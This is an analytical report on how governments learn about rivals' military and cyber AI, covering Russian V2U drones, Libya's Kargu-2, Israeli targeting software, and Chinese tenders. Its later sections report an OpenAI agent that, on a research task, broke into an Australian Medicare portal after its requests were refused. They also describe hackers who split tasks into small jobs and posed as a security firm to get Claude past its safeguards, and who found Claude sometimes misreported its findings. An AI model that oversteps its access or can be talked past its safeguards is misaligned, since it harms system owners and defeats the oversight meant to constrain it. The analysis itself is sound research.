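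By August, officials in Beijing feared Mythos could be used as an offensive weapon and wondered why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to anonymous sources cited by NDTV Profit. The officials were reportedly not planning immediate action against Anthropic, but were considering sanctions in case Washington moved against Chinese developers. The sources spoke shortly before President Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington on 24 September, when China had an interest in having its complaints heard.

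In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in the journal of the country's internet regulator that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber represented a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He listed six dangers from AI and presented the two models as a risk to Chinese infrastructure, according to Stan (2026) in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*. Chen also warned that foreign intelligence services were using web crawlers and data mining to collect Chinese secrets and personal data, according to Realtid's Swedish report *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*. He may have exaggerated these foreign threats, since his budget depends on them, and his article appeared days before the summit.

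Martin (2026) pointed out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. Chen, the head of China's main intelligence service, had publicly accepted that a rival had a dangerous AI capability about five months after it was announced and without a known attack. That counts against the claim that governments recognise a capability only when it is used militarily, but this one was fairly easy to recognise because the model's owner had announced it. Chen's article is also better evidence of what Beijing believed than of what it had spent on repairing its networks.

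## What the use of AI in war and cyber operations has revealed

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote in its annual threat assessment in March that AI had "been employed in recent conflicts to influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking". The agencies called this a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare, but they named no army, conflict or system. In the same passage they wrote only of AI's "potential" to influence cyber operations and uncrewed vehicles. By then Ukraine had published details of the AI processors inside Russian drones, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) had been public for four months.

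Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared the 2026 US intelligence assessment with earlier editions. In 2024 the agencies discussed military AI mostly as a possibility. In 2025 they noted Russia's use of it on the battlefield, especially against drones. In 2026 they gave AI a much larger place and described a change in warfare that had already begun. This sequence fits the idea that governments recognise a rival's AI capability after it is used. But the assessment is a public summary that deals mainly with the coming year, so the agencies may have secretly given officials the same warnings earlier. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that even this edition underestimated America's adversaries, particularly in cyberspace.

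### The V2U over Ukraine

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition, an armed drone that searches for a target and dives onto it. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that cadets from a tank school in Kazan appeared at a public event on 8 September 2024 with what look like V2Us, and that the first known attack came in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. In mid-May Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who had inspected recovered V2Us, said that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day. On 9 June Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) published an account of the drone's parts and said that it could search for and select targets by itself.

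Outsiders could therefore have seen the V2U five months before its first known use, but HUR did not explain the drone publicly until four months after that use. HUR said it first spotted the V2U at the Kazan event. Its analysts may have noticed it at the time or recognised it later in old photographs. Either way, they could have learned little about its software from photographs of its exterior.

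### What engineers can learn from a wrecked drone

Engineers who examine a recovered drone do much the same job as the Americans who repaired the captured Zero, but they also have to deal with software. They disarm the warhead, photograph the wreck and take it apart. They read the maker's name and model number on each chip, and follow the wiring to see which sensors feed which processor. This usually identifies the hardware beyond doubt, and a serial number may help investigators trace the buyer.

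Examining the software takes longer. If the drone's storage has survived, the engineers copy it before switching anything on, in case the drone erases its memory when it starts. A readable copy may contain stored maps, flight logs and the parameters of the model that recognises objects. The engineers can run that model on an identical processor, show it pictures of tanks, vans and tractors, and record which ones it picks out. Encryption or damage from the warhead can prevent this. The best-preserved drones are often those that failed, because a drone that works as intended blows itself up.

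HUR's published findings mostly concern hardware. The table combines them with interpretations from Long War Journal and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

| Part of the V2U | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson Orin processor on a Chinese board | The drone can run image recognition on board | Which objects the software recognises, and how reliably |
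| Camera and 128-gigabyte drive | It can find its way by comparing the ground with stored images | How well this works where shelling has changed the ground |
| Downward-facing laser sensor | It can measure its height and perhaps match the terrain to a map | Which of the two the sensor is for |
| A single GPS module | Its designers expected jamming and did not rely on satellites | How far it can fly accurately without them |
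| Mobile-data router with a Ukrainian SIM card | An operator can watch through the camera and steer | Whether anyone was steering on a particular flight |

Finding a Jetson processor shows that a drone could run a recognition model, but not that it carries a good one. Nvidia sells the Jetson family for many purposes, and Western drone makers such as Helsing and Skydio use it too. HUR's descriptions of the V2U also varied. In a statement quoted by Interfax-Ukraine, it said that the drone could autonomously search for and select targets, but its database of weapon parts, according to SMG Conferences, listed only "automatic targeting possible". HUR was also using the findings to draw attention to Western parts in Russian weapons, which gave it some reason to make the drone sound advanced.

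Beskrestnov described an attack in May 2025 that shows how little observers can learn about a drone's autonomy by watching it. Seven V2Us formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived at a cluster of vehicles and at people in a market. He thought the drones had detected the targets and started the attack without a pilot, and that coloured markings on their wings helped them to recognise each other. If so, their software either could not tell civilians from soldiers or treated civilian vehicles as fair targets because both armies use them. But people on the ground could have seen the same thing if a pilot had chosen the market using the mobile link, or if someone had programmed the location before take-off.

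Flight logs might settle such a question if they survived. The phone company's records for the Ukrainian SIM card might also show whether a drone was sending video in its last minutes. If it was sending almost nothing, a pilot was probably not steering it over that network. Neither HUR's statement nor Beskrestnov's posts, as these outlets report them, include evidence of this kind.

Ukraine did not need to know whether the V2U chooses its own targets before responding to it. Calibre Defence argues that the drone's main strength is probably its resistance to the jamming that had been stopping many ordinary drones. If the V2U can navigate by itself, jamming will do little against it, and defenders have to shoot it down. Ukrainian forces had already brought some down with interceptor drones by the time HUR published its findings. They were also receiving AI-equipped drones of their own, and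 Mahnken found that a rival's innovation is easier to recognise when the idea is already familiar.

A week before HUR's announcement, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop AI drones but expressed doubt that the drones had transformed the fighting. The V2U is consistent with this assessment, since fifty drones a day is few on a front where both sides were using thousands.

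Later in June 2025, Beskrestnov published pictures of another Jetson Orin from a downed Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone. UNITED24 Media reported that a Telegram channel with military connections had concluded from the remains that the drone was made in Iran and was not one of Russia's own copies. The Shahed also carried a radio modem that let an operator steer it from up to 150 kilometres away. As with the V2U, the wreckage showed that the drone could carry AI and that a person could fly it, but not which had been in control.

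A suspected Russian espionage group found a way to study Ukrainian drones without waiting for one to crash. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the group used Claude to break into the networks of drone makers and their suppliers, and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. After several days of reverse-engineering, the group had worked out the system's design, parts and suppliers, and details of a product the maker had not yet announced. A stolen kit could reveal more about the software than most wrecks would, and could do so before the product reached the front.

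### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The dispute over autonomy began earlier, in Libya, with the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors that dives at its target and explodes. Its maker, STM, advertised in a brochure that the drone used machine learning to attack vehicles or people, so foreign governments could read about the claimed capability.

In March 2020 forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government drove the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar, back from Tripoli. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops, and that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data connection. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study by Rešlová published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprints the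 passage.

The passage had been in a 548-page report for more than two months when, around the end of May 2021, news outlets began to report that robots might have hunted people without human control for the first time.

The panel never stated for certain that the weapons had killed anyone while operating unsupervised, as Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. The panel described how operators had programmed the drones, not what the drones did on a given day. The "or" in its sentence also leaves unclear which machines carried out which attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the report strongly implied autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate that way but saw no proof that it had. He also noted that the battle had involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it hard to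 say what had killed anyone.

Remains of a Kargu-2 turned up in Libya, though it was unclear who had launched it, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. The wreckage was good evidence that the weapon had been there, but it could not show whether the drone had attacked autonomously. As Kallenborn put it, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." STM then denied that its drone could strike autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. The denial seems inconsistent with STM's own advertising, but a company may exaggerate a feature in a brochure and play it down once journalists start asking about killer robots.

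The two sides also meant different things by "autonomous". Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, can circle for hours and dive without further instructions at any air-defence radar that switches on. If that counts, autonomous weapons had existed for decades by 2020. A weapon that used a camera and a trained model to pick out people in Libya would have been new. That task is much harder, and mistakes are more likely. An intelligence service would do better to ask which of these tasks a weapon can perform than whether it is autonomous.

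### Target selection in Gaza

When an army uses AI to choose targets and then bombs them with ordinary aircraft, the wreckage holds no trace of the software. Outsiders have learned about Israel's AI targeting systems from officers who spoke openly and others who spoke anonymously to journalists.

Much of this was public before the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Israeli officers had called their 11 days of fighting there in May 2021 the first AI war. In 2021 an Israeli officer, using his initials, published a book in English that described software for proposing large numbers of targets. The *Guardian* later identified him as Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. In June 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in an interview that one system had produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had previously found about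 50 a year in Gaza.

In November 2023 the Israeli army said a system called the Gospel was helping it produce targets quickly. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts by six intelligence officers of another system, Lavender, which rated how likely people were to be militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked roughly 3,700 people.

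The army replied that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The army and its critics agree that the software exists and that analysts consulted it, but disagree about what its output meant and how carefully people checked it. Outsiders still could not settle either point after six months of heavy use. Anonymous officers may exaggerate, and an army accused of unlawful killing has an interest in stressing human control. Only the records of the system and of the officers who approved the strikes could show who is right.

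The public statements of 2021 to 2023 gave foreign governments the useful warning. They described the capability and gave a rate of production before the war in which it became famous. The later leaks added details that an official statement was unlikely to contain, above all how officers used the system in practice.

### American operations in 2026

Foreign governments learned about the American use of AI in much the same way. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had used Claude, through software from the data company Palantir, in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. At the end of that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and newspapers reported that American commanders were using Claude there. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed publicly that his forces were using various AI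 tools to sort through large amounts of data. He said people would always make the final decision about what to shoot.

Cooper's statement is the most reliable of these because he was in charge and spoke on the record, but he did not say which models his forces used. The newspaper reports named one model but relied largely on unnamed sources and left its role unclear. Newspapers could describe a model as "used in the attack" whether it summarised intercepted messages or ranked targets for bombing.

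Before either operation, Chinese intelligence officers could have learned from the newspapers that the Pentagon was buying Anthropic's models, because in July 2025 it had announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Newspapers reported more from February 2026, after the operation in Venezuela. The Cipher Brief says the relationship broke down publicly when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Anyone following the dispute could learn that Claude was running on classified networks, and which uses the two sides were arguing about. OpenAI's Pentagon contract also revealed that the company's models could run only in the cloud, so the armed forces could not build them into weapons or into equipment that has to work without a connection.

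### An espionage campaign run on Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days its investigators traced the activity to a group they labelled GTG-1002 and described as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts had succeeded, and published its account in November.

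An operator began by entering a target. A framework the group had built then split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked like ordinary security work, and the operators told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. Claude mostly used widely available hacking tools. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

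Experts already knew that an attack like the GTG-1002 campaign was possible. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* noted that researchers at New York University had automated much of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT. A few months before the campaign, Anthropic had also caught hackers using Claude with closer human direction. GTG-1002 added evidence that a state-linked group was using AI this way against real targets, and that the attacks sometimes worked.

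Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but this figure depends heavily on what one counts. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, which would put the operator's share of the time between about 1% and 14%. These figures exclude the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. His estimate is more useful to a defender because it suggests how many more targets a group of a given size could attack.

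Anthropic also argued that the speed of the requests, several per second at times, proved that Claude was working autonomously. People could not have typed requests that fast, but an ordinary script could have sent them. The company's logs of what Claude decided at each step would be much better evidence, but it has not published them.

Critics focused on this secrecy. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise the same attacker. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other victims therefore could not tell from the report that they had been attacked. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jen Easterly, a former head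 of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had actually speeded up. Klein replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with firms and laboratories, but this does not help anyone else to check its claims.

The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited similarities to the methods and infrastructure of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would have interested the Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could imitate the pattern. The holiday break is somewhat stronger evidence. Klein said he had further evidence that he could not disclose.

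Chinese state hackers and a suspected Russian group both used Claude, an American model, and the simplest explanation is that they found it useful enough to risk losing their accounts. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, wondered why the Chinese hackers would use a model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That would fit the logic of revealing a capability to deter a rival, but the hackers disguised their requests and lied about who they were. The suspected Russian group, in a case Anthropic reported later, also tried hard to stay hidden, automatically rebuilding its malware whenever security software recognised it.

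The campaign therefore showed that a group linked to the Chinese state could organise an attack around an American model, but it revealed little about China's own models. Anthropic could see the campaign only because the hackers were its customers, and the company acknowledges that it cannot see how other models are used. If a similar group ran DeepSeek on its own computers, no American company would have the logs.

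A sophisticated cyberattack is now weaker evidence of a state's involvement than it used to be. By September 2026, Anthropic was warning that sophistication had stopped being a reliable sign of who was responsible, because criminals and lone activists were using AI to run campaigns that would recently have needed a skilled team. Analysts may therefore find it harder to attribute an attack even as they get better at recognising when AI was used.

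Officials can also misattribute an operation, or at least claim more than the public evidence supports. Defense One reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in March 2026 that a Chinese-run operation had used an AI tool the previous August to extort hospitals, governments and religious institutions. In August 2025, Anthropic had described an operation with very similar victims, but attributed it to a cybercriminal and did not mention China. Gabbard may have had secret intelligence or meant a different case, or somebody may have confused the extortion operation with GTG-1002.

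### An intrusion that Australia did not notice

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can use tools and take a series of actions by itself, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent was not carrying out an attack for anyone, and OpenAI says it did not intend the break-in. The case is relevant here because the government did not know about the break-in.

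The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

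Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath using nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, before dawn | The agent breaks into the portal (still 18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
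| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the flaw is real |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

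OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the intrusion in its own records and another four to tell Australia. The company said it spent those four weeks validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. After the email arrived, the news took another nine days to reach the people who could act on it. In the terms used for rival programmes, detection came from outside and recognition came later, even though the sender had named itself and explained the method.

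Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the intrusion was "not super-sophisticated". A foreign intelligence service would not have emailed Australia about such an intrusion, as OpenAI did, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered this one without that email.

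One old and little-protected statistics portal is a poor guide to how well Australia watches its defence networks. Some victims do notice attacks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an attack on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July 2026, before OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and nobody has published a count of how many already knew. Such a count would give a rough idea of how often the use of AI against a computer network goes unnoticed. The claim that governments recognise a rival's AI capability when it is used assumes that they can tell when that happens.

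### What China showed before using it in war

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so almost everything that outsiders know about its military AI comes from peacetime evidence. At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, some apparently meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, as well as very large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. Foreign analysts could measure the machines in photographs and estimate their range and payload, but could not tell how much they could do without an operator or whether all of them worked.

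An exercise or a filmed test can show more, because the machines have to move. In January 2026 Chinese state television broadcast a test and said that one soldier was supervising a swarm of more than 200 drones. The film is reasonable evidence that the army is working on swarms and wants others to know. It is weaker evidence of how the swarm would perform in battle, since the producers chose the footage and nobody was jamming the drones or shooting at them. Very few people can also fly hundreds of drones in a pre-programmed light show.

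Procurement notices attract less attention but are often more useful, because a military writes them to buy what it wants, not to impress foreigners. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military had awarded in 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were private companies and universities, which an analyst would have missed by watching only the state-owned firms that traditionally supply the military.

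In October 2025 Reuters reported that its search of Chinese tenders, patents and research papers had found a dozen tenders from that year in which military bodies mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Such tenders help to show who wants to install a model, which testing the model cannot do. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms company, had also advertised a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, that found DeepSeek in the army's plans to modernise its medical services. Medical uses are less alarming than drones and may be more typical.

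Tenders are also limited as evidence. They may describe equipment that the army hopes to buy but ends up not buying. Reuters, for example, could not establish whether the army ever bought the packs of AI-controlled robot dogs it requested in November 2024. The most sensitive purchases never appear on a public website, and tenders cannot show how good a secret model is.

The US government has nonetheless acted on evidence of this kind without waiting for a war. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, in part because it said the Chinese military was using such computing to improve the speed and accuracy of its decisions, planning and autonomous systems. Congress later barred the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek. The chip controls are the more important example, because they were costly to American companies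 and officials justified them by citing a rival's military use of AI that had not yet appeared in combat. They were aimed partly at what China might build next, so they do not show that American officials knew accurately what it already had.
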